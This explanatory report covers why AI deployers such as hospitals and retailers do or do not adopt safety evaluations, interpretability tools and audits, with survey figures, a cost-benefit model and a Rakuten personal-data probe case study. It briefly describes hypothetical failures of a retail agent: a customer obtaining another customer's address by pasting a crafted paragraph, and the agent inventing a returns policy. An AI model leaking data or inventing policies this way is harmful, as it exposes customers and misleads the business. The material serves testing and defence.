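# Getting AI deployers to adopt safety evaluations, interpretability tools and audits they have not requested

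## What deployers are being asked to adopt, and how many already do

An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the system. Examples include a hospital that runs software to predict which patients will deteriorate and an employer that ranks job applications with a bought-in tool. A developer is an organisation that builds or trains the model or system. Developers, especially the few companies that train the largest models, get most of the attention in debates about AI safety. But deployers are far more numerous, and they decide which tasks a system performs, which data it receives and which people it affects. Many never test their systems for safety, look at how they work internally or have them independently examined, and they do not ask others to do this for them. Researchers, non-profit groups, software vendors, insurers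 and legislators have tried to change that with measures ranging from free software to legal duties.

### A retailer and its customer-service agent

A household-goods retailer might buy a customer-service agent from a software vendor. The agent is a program that answers customers in writing and can also look up an order, change a delivery address or issue a refund up to some limit. The vendor built it on a large language model that a third company trained. The vendor and the model company are both developers, and the retailer is the deployer, though nobody on its staff may ever have trained a model.

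The model company has probably tested its model before release, perhaps at length. It may have checked whether the model helps people make weapons, or whether users can talk it into breaking its rules. The retailer needs a model that passes those tests, but the model company ran them without the retailer's returns instructions, product database (including its errors), refund system or customers. The retailer would also want to know whether the agent invents a returns period that the shop then has to honour, whether a customer can get somebody else's address by pasting the right paragraph into the chat, and what the agent does when someone writes that a heater has caught fire. The vendor is better placed to test for these problems, but it sells the same product to many shops and tests it on its own sample data. Either company can also change the agent after the sale, for instance by switching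 to a newer model, so a test from March may no longer apply to the agent the retailer is running in June.

Hospitals face the same difficulty. Paige Nong, a health-policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, points out in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, that hospitals with few resources buy predictive models off the shelf. The developer may have designed such a model for patients who are very different from the buyer's. Deployers also alter what they buy, and a hospital that has rewritten a model's prompts runs a system that its vendor never tested. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that about half of the hospitals that use AI report some "self-developed" AI, and they think most of this consists of changes to commercial models, such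 as rewritten prompts.

A local evaluation is a test run on the deployer's own data and in its own setting. Most of the figures below are for local evaluations.

### Evaluations, interpretability tools and audits

People who sell or promote checks on AI systems often use "assurance" to mean measuring whether a system is trustworthy and communicating the result. The term covers several products that need different access and support different conclusions.

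A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a system behaves harmfully or fails dangerously in a stated use. For the retailer, a tester might write 300 conversations in which a customer tries to get another customer's address, run them on a copy of the agent connected to a dummy order system, and score the replies by rules fixed beforehand. The retailer's own staff, the vendor or a hired firm can do this. The tester needs to be able to talk to the agent, and the copy needs the same instructions and tools as the live version, but nobody needs access to the model's internals. The test produces a failure rate and the transcripts that support it.

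An evaluation cannot show that failures are absent. If the agent gives away an address in 1% of such attempts, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Passing all 300 therefore makes a failure rate above 1% unlikely but gives little evidence about lower rates. Even this holds only if the test conversations resemble the ones real customers will write, and the result is no evidence about kinds of attack the tester did not think of.

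An interpretability tool explains a model's outputs or reads its internal workings. Some tools vary the input and record which changes alter the output. For a hospital's risk score, they can list the factors that pushed one patient's score up. Anyone who can query the system can use these tools. Other tools read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a conversation involves attempted fraud. Running a probe requires access to the activations, which a retailer lacks if it reaches its agent through a vendor's website. The retailer then depends on the developer to run the probe, unless the vendor built the agent on a model whose parameters anyone can download.

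An interpretability tool gives the deployer a score or an explanation for each case. A probe's score covers only the property the probe was trained to detect, and is sometimes wrong even about that. If a fraud probe flags nothing, other kinds of harm are still possible. An explanation can sound plausible and still be wrong about how the model produced its output. Neither shows, for example, whether a retailer's refund went to the right person.

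An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, by someone independent of those who built or run it. When the deployer's own staff carry it out, it is an internal audit. The auditor needs access to contracts, policies, complaint logs, records of earlier tests, staff for interviews and often the running system. An audit can include an evaluation, for instance when the auditor repeats the retailer's 300 conversations. It ends in a report on where the organisation meets the criteria and where it falls short, and sometimes in a certificate, which is a statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a named standard. An audit can miss problems that its criteria don't cover. If the criteria require a written procedure for complaints about the agent, the auditor may find that the procedure meets them without discovering that the agent gives away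 addresses.

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients has done an evaluation, not an audit, though people often use "audit" for any check on an AI system. The distinction matters for the numbers below.

### Two ways of raising adoption

Supply-push means raising adoption by creating a safety tool, or making one cheaper or easier to use, before anyone asks for it. For example, a non-profit might publish a free set of test conversations for retail agents, or a vendor might ship its agent with the tests already switched on.

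Demand creation means raising adoption by changing what the deployer gains or loses, through customers, insurers, publicity or law. For example, a retailer has the same tests available as before, but an office-supplies customer now refuses to sign without seeing the results, or an insurer charges more if the retailer has none.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures on deployers come from US hospitals. Every year the American Hospital Association sends hospital chief executives a questionnaire on information technology and asks them to have the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. Since 2023 it has included questions on predictive models, software that estimates things such as a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. Respondents state what share of these models the hospital has evaluated for accuracy, and what share for bias (worse performance for some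 groups of patients than others), using data from their own "hospital or health system". They can answer all, most, some, few, none or don't know.

Nong and her co-authors analysed the 2023 answers, from 2,425 acute-care hospitals, in the journal *Health Affairs*. As McDill summarises the results, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. The study put the number of users at 1,696, according to MedTech Dive; 61% of them had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, hospitals that belonged to a larger system and hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to do both, as Healthcare Dive reported. (Among the reasons for not testing, Nong's team suggested cost, missing skills and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study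 says*.)

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), compares that year with the next. It separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. In the table, every row after the first two uses the "all or most" measure, and all percentages are shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI.

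| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, tested at least a few models | 80% | 82% | 73% | 74% |
| All, tested all or most models | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |
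| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

The first two rows help in interpreting the 61% and 44% reported in *Health Affairs*. Those figures are close to the 2023 shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models, and well below the 80% and 73% that tested at least a few. The often-repeated finding that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias is therefore best read as meaning that fewer than half check all or most of their models, since nearly three quarters check at least a few.

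The rise in 2024 could partly reflect differences between the two surveys. Chang and colleagues give the same wording and answer options for the evaluation question in both years, and the only addition in 2024 was an item on monitoring models already in use (58% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models, and 79% monitored at least a few). But the question on whether a hospital uses predictive AI changed from a checklist in 2023 to a yes, no or don't know answer for each type of model in 2024. Because that question helps determine which hospitals count as users, the two years' percentages may be based on slightly different groups. The response rate also fell, from 58% to 51%.

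*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two surveys and reports almost the same shares: 62.6% and 70.7% for accuracy, and 45% and 56.9% for bias. This confirms the arithmetic but adds no independent evidence. Huang and colleagues also found that hospitals that did not respond were smaller, more rural and less often part of a system than those that did. Both teams weight the responses to adjust for this, but as Huang and colleagues note, weights correct only for observable characteristics. If hospitals that test are also more likely to answer a survey about testing, the published shares are too high in both years.

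A changed tick box and a lower response rate could account for a few points, but they seem unlikely to account for 13 points on bias, so some of the rise is probably real. The growth came from hospitals that went from testing some of their models to testing most. The share that test at least a few models changed by two points for accuracy and one for bias, which Chang and colleagues describe as steady, so there was almost no progress among hospitals that do not test at all.

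The growth was also uneven. Among hospitals that belong to systems, the share testing for accuracy rose 10 points and the share testing for bias rose 16. Among independent hospitals, the share testing for accuracy did not rise, and the share testing for bias rose one point. The split between customers of the leading records vendor and customers of its competitors looks much the same. Testing plausibly spreads through head offices and large suppliers. The survey question counts a test on data from the "health system", so a central team can test a model once and each member hospital can truthfully report it. The number of hospitals that test would then overstate the number of organisations that decided to test. The for-profit hospitals had identical figures for accuracy and bias in both years, which looks very much like a few chains giving one answer for all their sites, although Chang and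 colleagues do not say so.

Many hospitals do not know whether their models have been tested or monitored. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. Since 82% had tested at least a few models for accuracy, only about 3% said they had tested none. For bias, the figure was about 5%. Most hospitals that did not report testing for accuracy or bias therefore did not know whether anyone had tested, even though the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

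*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) applies a stricter standard to the 2024 answers, counting accuracy tests, bias tests and monitoring only where they covered most or all of a hospital's models. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 46.7% had all three practices and 32.6% had none. The share that tested accuracy, 65.6%, is lower than the 71% in the federal brief, probably because the paper also counts hospitals whose models run outside the patient-record system. Of the hospitals with none of the three practices, 28.2% had already connected generative AI, software that writes text, to their patient records.

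That newer technology is closer to the retailer's agent, and it has spread fast. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI tools connected to their record system, according to Everson and colleagues, and 61% did in 2025, according to Richwine and colleagues. Including unconnected tools, the 2025 figure is 77%. Of all hospitals, 32% had a chatbot that talks to patients, and 83% of those got it entirely from sources other than their records vendor. If testing has so far spread through that vendor, the chatbots have probably been tested least.

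Their paper covers the use of generative AI and its sources of supply, but gives no matching figure for testing. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) does ask what share of generative tools a hospital has evaluated on its own data for accuracy (for example, whether the text is useful) and for bias, and what share it monitors after introducing them. The association's later questionnaire (2026) repeats these questions and lists agents that complete tasks autonomously as a new type of AI.

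Interviews with 27 leaders of US health organisations give some idea of what a "yes" to such questions may cover. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group, and the research firm KLAS conducted them in May and June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 93% of the organisations had deployed AI from outside suppliers, and 92% of those (23 of 25) had evaluated it. Only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. Most tested with analytics tools that came with their record system or from a vendor. Some used "validation" to mean checking that the tool fits the workflow, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and clinical safety over time. The sample is too small to give national percentages, but it is a reason to treat the 82% in the federal brief as an upper limit on serious testing of predictive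 models.

### Other industries

Figures from outside health care are less reliable. Deloitte's 2026 report *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries who were directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Only 21% said that their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents, while 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what an agent may decide without human approval, live monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails.

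This does not measure whether retailers test their agents. A retailer could have every item on the list without ever having tried to trick its agent into revealing an address, or could lack live monitoring despite a thorough evaluation before launch. An audit trail is a log of what the agent did, which an auditor may use, but a retailer can have one without ever having been audited.

The answers are also respondents' judgements of their own organisations, with no fixed threshold for "mature", and people who run an AI programme have some reason to rate it favourably. Deloitte has the opposite incentive, because it sells advice on AI governance and benefits if the governance gap looks large. The hospital survey is a better measure because respondents reported whether they had tested models on their own organisation's data, and how many models they had tested. The 21% is useful mainly as a sign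 that executives themselves regard controls on agents as unfinished.

### The missing figure on audits

None of these surveys shows how many deployers pay for an independent audit. In the AI sections of the 2025 and 2026 hospital questionnaires, the closest question is about who is accountable for evaluating models. The choices are a senior executive, an AI committee, another committee, department heads, IT staff or none of the above. All the named choices are internal, so a hospital could not report that it had hired an outside auditor. Deloitte's figure is about an organisation's own controls.

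The hospital forms also contain no questions about interpretability tools or about whether a test ever led a hospital to change or withdraw a model. A campaign to increase the number of audits among retailers, for example, therefore has no baseline, and its organisers would have to collect one first. Because people use the word "audit" loosely, they would need to ask who examined the system, against what criteria, and who paid, not just whether a company audits its AI.

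## Finding out why a deployer has not asked

A deployer that has never asked for a safety test may not have thought about it, or may have compared the benefits with the drawbacks and decided against it. Anyone hoping to change its mind needs to know how the firm sees that comparison, because each way of raising adoption changes a different part of it.

### The decision as an inequality

A firm that considers only its own money will test a system if

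C + D < (r × p × s × L) + B

- C is the cost of the test, including staff time.
- D is the expected cost to the firm of what the test may reveal, such as a delayed launch or a written record that the firm knew of a fault.
- p is the chance of an incident in a given year.
- L is the total harm an incident does, to everyone it affects, in dollars.
- s is the share of that harm that the firm itself bears.
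- r is the fraction of the risk that the test removes.
- B is any other gain from having tested: extra sales, cheaper insurance or legal protection.

A test reduces risk only if someone fixes the faults it finds. So r is roughly the share of the risk that comes from faults the test would detect, multiplied by the share of those faults that the firm fixes. If a test would detect the faults behind half of the risk, and the firm fixes four fifths of them, r is 0.4.

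The example is again the household-goods retailer and its customer-service agent, and all the numbers are invented. The test costs $60,000. D is zero, which assumes that faults are free to fix and cause no legal trouble. Each year the agent has a 5% chance of doing something seriously wrong, such as giving out customers' addresses, which would cause $4 million of harm in total. The retailer would bear 30% of that in compensation and lost sales, and its customers would bear the rest. The test removes 40% of the risk, and B is zero because nobody rewards the retailer for testing.

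The expected harm is 5% of $4 million, or $200,000 a year. The test would prevent 40% of that, or $80,000, and the retailer's share of the saving would be $24,000. The retailer declines to spend $60,000 to save $24,000, although the test is worth buying for society as a whole. If the retailer bore 80% of the harm, it would save $64,000 and buy the test.

With s at 0.3, the retailer would buy the test only if the price fell below $24,000 or the test brought in more than $36,000 of other benefits. Improving the test would not be enough, because even one that removed all of the risk would save the retailer only $60,000, which is exactly its price. With s at 0.8, the retailer buys the test, but comes out ahead by only $4,000. A one-in-ten chance that the test causes a launch delay costing $50,000 would make D $5,000 and reverse the decision.

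These sums cover one year. If the result stayed valid for three years, the retailer would save $72,000 and would buy the test even with s at 0.3. But results stay valid for less time if the vendor keeps changing the agent.

The firm also has to act on guesses about most of these terms. A retailer that puts the chance of an incident at 1% instead of 5% expects to save $4,800. The firm's attitude to risk matters too. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty (the standard deviation of the return times the firm's risk aversion). A cautious firm would therefore pay more for a test than the inequality implies, because the test makes a very bad year less likely. Tomei et al. add that during periods of hype firms may underestimate both their risk aversion and the spread of possible outcomes, which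 would make them willing to pay less.

Each of the levers in the later sections works on one or more of these terms.

| Lever | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A tool that solves a problem the deployer already has | Raises B |
| Free tools, built-in checks and subsidised tests | Lowers C |
| A test from outside, with published results | Takes most of C off the deployer, corrects its guess at p, and raises s if bad publicity follows |
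| Customers who require evidence of safety | Raises B |
| Insurance that costs less for firms that test | Raises B |
| Law | Liability raises s, a safe harbour raises B and can lower D, and a penalty for not testing has the same effect as a higher B |

Insurance can also discourage testing. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the retailer tests, the policy only lowers s, because the insurer pays for part of the harm.

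### Why a firm may understand the risk and still decline

Harm to outsiders keeps s low. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. Tomei and colleagues treat AI risk as a market failure partly for this reason, and the UK Government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* (2023) has headings for externalities and misaligned incentives in its problem statement. Contracts can lower s further. According to Tomei and colleagues, some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, promises to cover their losses, to keep up sales. If an indemnity cut the retailer's share of the harm from 30% to 10%, the test would save the retailer only $8,000. The vendor would then have more reason to test but would still lack the retailer's refund rules and customer records.

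B stays low when buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this problem using the market for used cars, where the seller knows which cars are bad ("lemons") and the buyer does not. Suppose that half of the customer-service agents on sale are safe and worth $100,000 to a retailer, and the other half are unsafe and worth $40,000. A retailer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70,000. If a safe agent costs $80,000 to build, its makers lose money at that price and leave the market, and the unsafe agents remain. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes AI purchasing in much the same way: buyers have no reliable, independent basis for knowing whether a system will perform as promised, and vendors of good systems cannot credibly set them apart from weak ones. (Resaro sells AI testing, so it has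 an interest in this diagnosis.)

The retailer has the same problem with its own customers. Shoppers cannot see whether it has tested its agent, so it gains few sales by testing. A credible certificate could fix this, but only if shoppers notice it and firms that have not tested cannot get one.

A deployer's fear of learning about faults raises D. If a tester reports in March that the agent gives out addresses, and the retailer keeps it running, a customer harmed in June can cite the report as evidence that the retailer knew. The retailer could get the fault fixed, but it may have to wait for the vendor, and the report exists in the meantime. How much this matters depends on the law.

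One part of a firm can also bear the costs while another gets the benefits. Suppose the customer-service department decides whether to test, pays the $60,000 and answers for any delay, while the legal and risk departments benefit from fewer claims. Even with s at 0.8, the customer-service department saves nothing. In such a firm, changing who pays for the test may work better than a discount.

### What deployers say is stopping them

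Three British studies asked people in industry or government what holds assurance back. *Industry temperature check* (2022), by a government unit called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, drew on roundtables, interviews and an online survey. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviews with 30 more. The same unit, since renamed, was behind this report, so the two reports are not fully independent. Karner, Knack and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute carried out 15 interviews with government and industry for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), which a centre at Imperial College London supported.

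CDEI asked respondents in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles to pick the three most pressing barriers in their sector, and lack of knowledge or skills ranked as a high priority in all three sectors. In Karner and colleagues' interviews, organisations without their own experts had more reason to hire outside testers, but they also struggled to say what they needed or to judge what was on offer. A deployer that has not asked for a test may therefore want one but need help writing the specification.

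Many deployers also assume that somebody else has done the checking. CDEI found that recruitment firms buying AI tools may assume the supplier has done the necessary checks, and that many did not know they might have to monitor the tools themselves. Karner and colleagues report a similar assumption among government buyers, that "all procured systems are already assured". A firm that believes this will set p close to zero, and will also see little value in a second test because it expects the test to find nothing new. The large share of hospitals that did not know whether anyone had tested their predictive models fits the same pattern.

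DSIT's survey suggests that the more demanding tests are less well known. Nearly all respondents knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it fail. The retailer most needs red teaming, to find out whether its agent can be tricked into revealing an address, but most business leaders have not heard of it. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their organisation's AI systems comply with existing UK regulations. That figure covers firms that build AI as well as firms that use it.

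CDEI ranked the financial cost of standards as a low priority for automated vehicles and did not list it for recruitment or finance. This is weak evidence about the cost of tests, because buying and following a published standard is only one expense, and the recruitment sample was small. CDEI also names lack of money as a common barrier, especially for small firms. "Lack of demand" means that neither senior managers nor customers ask for assurance, which corresponds to a B close to zero in the inequality. CDEI ranked it as a high priority in recruitment and automated vehicles and a medium one in finance.

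Some of the eight demand-side barriers in Karner and colleagues' study are specific to defence and security, such as the need for suppliers with security clearances. Others could apply almost anywhere, including confusion about what assurance covers, slow purchasing and a lack of places to run realistic tests. One interviewee said that colleagues see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than delivery. A product team anywhere would probably describe D the same way.

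Most of the barriers in these reports apply to firms that have not made the comparison, because they don't know the risks, the available tests or who is responsible. The economists' explanations, externalities and fear of liability, apply to firms that have made it and decided against testing. Neither CDEI's ranking nor the list by Karner and colleagues includes a wish not to know about faults, or the fact that most of the harm would fall on somebody else. These omissions are only weak evidence that such motives are rare, since few managers would admit them to a government researcher, and harm to other people may not strike them as a barrier. DSIT's report does contain some evidence of the incentive problem. Most users of assurance currently seek it to reduce risks to their reputation, so they are buying protection against harm that affects them.

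Training and guidance are therefore likely to work on firms that would lose heavily from an incident but have not realised it. A retailer that bears 30% of the harm would learn from the same training that the test costs it more than it saves.

### When a deployer is right to decline

Setting s to 1 shows whether a refusal is bad for society or only bad for the tester's business. If the test costs more than all the harm it would prevent, for everyone, the deployer should usually decline it. The retailer's test is worth its cost, since it prevents $80,000 of harm for $60,000. If it removed only a quarter of the risk, it would prevent $50,000 of harm, which is less than it costs.

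Some of the tests on the market may well be that weak. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls the quality of British assurance services unclear, and no nationally accredited organisation certifies assurance skills. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report in which about 38% of AI governance tools had problems with their metrics. The roadmap says these tools may "utilise" metrics that could cause harm, while DSIT's 2024 report says "mention, recommend, or incorporate", which would include a tool that only refers to a bad metric. Either way, a buyer that cannot judge the quality of testers faces Akerlof's problem again when choosing one.

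The work may also duplicate something the deployer already does. Karner and colleagues report that one organisation in the British intelligence services runs its own reviews and audits and buys outside tools only for some specialist tests. Security organisations built this capacity when the outside market barely existed. Other organisations prefer internal checks because vetting a new supplier takes time and their own processes seem to cost nothing. These are good reasons to decline a supplier, though the public then gets no independent check. A campaigner who counted only purchases from outside firms would wrongly conclude that these organisations were not interested.

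A test may cost a small firm more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a corner shop uses the same agent, with the same 5% chance of an incident, but the total harm would be $200,000. A test that removes 40% of the risk prevents $4,000 of harm a year, so it isn't worth $60,000 even if the shop bears all of the harm. Twenty such shops could share one test for $3,000 each, which is less than the harm it would prevent at each shop, but each would rather wait for the others to pay. Frontier Economics, in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, lists coordination failure and positive externalities among four barriers to the market, and the shops face both. A shared test would still miss problems specific to each shop.

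Certification can be slow as well as expensive. The closest figures come from cybersecurity. A 2021 survey cited in DSIT's roadmap found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, took six months to a year on average. An AI vendor could replace its model several times in that time. Many firms opted out of the scheme because of the cost.

A deployer may also reasonably wait for the rules to settle. CDEI found considerable reluctance to spend money on techniques or standards that might not fit future regulation. That risk is a reason to postpone an expensive certificate, but a poor one for postponing a test of whether the system leaks addresses, since the result is useful under any rules.

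### Will demand appear on its own?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that it can become a profitable business and will spread fastest that way. They expect companies to pay to avoid unsafe AI as lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the loss of staff make it more expensive. They usually cite cybersecurity, which grew into a large industry as breaches became more costly. Selling a product also quickly shows a safety organisation whether anybody wants it, which a grant does not. The standard objection is that customers pay for what helps them now, so a company that depends on them may drift away from the risks that matter most.

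Some evidence suggests that the market for AI assurance is growing. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) describes "burgeoning demand" for assurance technology, and many of the people CDEI spoke to believed strongly that assurance gives a firm a competitive edge. DSIT's 2024 report counted 84 British companies that specialise in AI assurance, compared with 17 in a government study the year before. Its headline count of 524 suppliers is less informative because it also includes 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopt AI and assure it in-house. None of these counts shows how many deployers have bought an independent test.

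In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that ordinary assurance has "organic market demand" because it covers a narrow band of risks close to a company's short-term commercial interest. Safety-focused evaluations, which look for dangerous abilities and tendencies in new models, mostly lack this demand. They depend on governments to fund them through grants and contracts, or to give the results some force, for instance by making them a condition for releasing a model. Leicht is writing about tests of developers' models, but the inequality suggests that his point also applies to deployers.

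A firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets runs a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $2 billion of harm. A test that removes 40% of that risk prevents $800,000 of expected harm a year. The company can bear at most 1% of the harm, so the test saves it at most $8,000 a year. The worse the possible disaster, the smaller the share the company bears, and market growth does not change this. A firm also has no experience of rare disasters to learn from, whereas it can see the effects of a bad refund policy within a week.

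Leicht also worries that if evaluations have no effect on deployment, everyone will learn to ignore them, so more uptake "might make things worse". In the inequality, r is zero for a test that nobody acts on.

Demand for even ordinary assurance seems lower than Leicht's distinction implies. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Jacob Pratt of Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes companies and campaign groups, writes that deployers' demand for independent assurance is low. He blames unclear regulation, little awareness of what assurance offers, worries about exposing proprietary systems and limited knowledge of the risks. At a workshop he helped to run in Glasgow, 52% of those attending named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Of 76 respondents asked what would raise demand, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as registers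 of AI uses and reporting of incidents. People who attend a workshop on AI assurance are likely to favour more of it, so the poll is better evidence that demand is low than that legislation would raise it.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because the lawsuits and fines that are supposed to make safety profitable depend on law. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as the drivers of demand. On this evidence, demand is most likely to arise on its own where failures are frequent and visible and the deployer bears the losses. Waiting for the market looks like a mistake when the risk is a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

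### Questions to ask a deployer

The person who runs the product, the person responsible for risk and whoever signs the contracts may answer these questions differently, so it is best to ask them separately.

- *Who has tested this system, on whose data, and can you show me the report?* A recent test in the deployer's own setting may mean that it needs nothing more. If the answer is that the vendor must have done it, and there is no report, the deployer should ask the vendor for evidence, as a condition of the contract if possible.
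- *What is the worst thing the system could plausibly do, and who would pay for it?* If the deployer would pay and has never thought about it, a demonstration of the failure on its own system may be enough. If other people would pay, s is low, and the levers are liability and publicity.
- *Has a customer, an insurer or a regulator ever asked for evidence of safety?* If nobody has, B is close to zero, and it may be more productive to approach the deployer's largest customers or its insurer. If somebody has, the deployer already has a reason to test and probably needs a cheaper or simpler way to do it.
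- *Would you accept the test if it were free?* A yes points to subsidies, shared tests and built-in checks. A no means that the price was not the real objection. If the deployer would agree provided that only its lawyers saw the result, it fears a documented fault, and a safe harbour might help. If it still refuses, it may distrust the test, and should see what the test has found elsewhere.
- *Whose budget would pay, and whose problems would it solve?* If the product team would pay for the risk team's benefit, either the risk team should pay or the tool should also solve a problem that the product team has.
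- *What would you do if the test found a serious fault?* A deployer that can switch the system off or make the vendor repair it has a use for the result. One that can do neither needs a better contract before it needs a test.

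## Choosing a tool that solves a problem the deployer already has

A deployer that sees no point in a safety test may still have problems that a safety tool would solve. Its customers may type their home addresses into a chat window, and the deployer then forwards those addresses to an outside model company. It may use a second language model to check every conversation, which is slow and expensive. If it lends money, the law may require it to tell people why it rejected their applications. Someone who wants the deployer to adopt an interpretability tool can offer it as a safety measure or as a solution to one of these problems.

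The second offer raises B, the gain from a tool apart from any reduction in risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the household-goods retailer handles 2 million conversations a year and spends 3 cents on each to have a large language model check it, or $60,000 in total. A detector that does the same job at a tenth of the price saves $54,000 a year. The retailer would want it even if it put the chance of a serious incident at zero, though an offer based only on safety would not persuade such a firm.

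The one advantage of the safety offer is that a firm that buys a tool to prevent serious harm has a reason to check whether it does. If the firm buys the tool to save money instead, it will judge the tool by its savings and drop it when something cheaper appears.

This section mainly discusses interpretability because deployers seldom ask for it by name. A customer-service manager may well have a privacy problem or a monitoring bill, but is unlikely to describe either as a need to examine a model's internal workings.

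### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten is a Japanese e-commerce company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan. It wanted to keep names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents from reaching outside model providers, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, began working with Rakuten in 2024. The results below come from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), a technical account written by staff of both companies, which both look better if the system works.

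The filter relies on a second, fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose parameters anyone can download. Goodfire calls it a sidecar because it runs beside the main model. The sidecar never answers the user, and the filter uses only the numbers the sidecar computes while reading the message.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. They depend on the context as well as the token, so "Jordan" in a delivery address produces different numbers from "Jordan" in a question about holidays. A single number rarely means much by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers.

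A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a longer one made up mostly of zeros. Goodfire trained one on activations from the model's twelfth layer. The encoder turns the 4,096 numbers into 32,768 and keeps only the largest few, and a decoder rebuilds the list from those. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt list is close to the original. Because so few entries are active at once, they tend to specialise, and many come to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a street name. Researchers call these entries features. This stage uses ordinary English and Japanese web text and needs no labels.

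The labels come in when Goodfire trains the probe. Each token in the training messages is marked as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire runs the messages through Llama and the encoder and trains a classifier to predict the label from the features. If h is the list of activations for a token, W the encoder's matrix and TopK the step that sets all but the largest entries to zero, then

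z = TopK(W × h), and prediction = classifier(z)

A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, worked best as the classifier. It classifies each token separately so that Rakuten can delete the address and keep the rest of the customer's question.

Real personal data was too sensitive to train on, so every training message was synthetic. A probe trained this way may learn quirks of the synthetic messages (for example, that an address always follows the words "my address is") and miss real personal details. So Goodfire also tested the probes on real Rakuten messages, which varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal details.

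Rakuten cared most about recall, the share of personal details that the detector finds, because any detail it misses goes to an outside company. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are correct. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table compares the probe on sparse-autoencoder features with the alternatives Goodfire tried.

| Alternative | Detection | Cost |
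|---|---|---|
| Probes on raw activations | Worse recall, especially on real messages | Similar, since both use the same sidecar |
| DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task | Equal recall when the whole detail must match exactly, better when half of it is enough | Not compared in the text, but the model is considerably smaller |
| The same Llama model, asked in words to find personal data | F1 of 51%, against 96% for the probe | Slightly higher, because it has to write an answer |
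| GPT-5 Mini as judge | Comparable | About 10 times higher |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as judge | Comparable | About 500 times higher |

An F1 of 96% is less reassuring for this purpose than it looks, because a filter with that score could miss nothing or could miss about 8 details in every 100. The higher miss rate applies if every flag is correct, since recall is then 0.96 / 1.04, or about 92%. The jump from 51% to 96% also overstates the benefit of looking inside the model, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the prompted model had only instructions. Goodfire itself notes that fine-tuning can work well on this task.

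Goodfire's customer story advertises "best-in-class recall". That is true among the probes, but the fine-tuned DeBERTa model equalled the winning probe on one measure of recall and beat it on the other.

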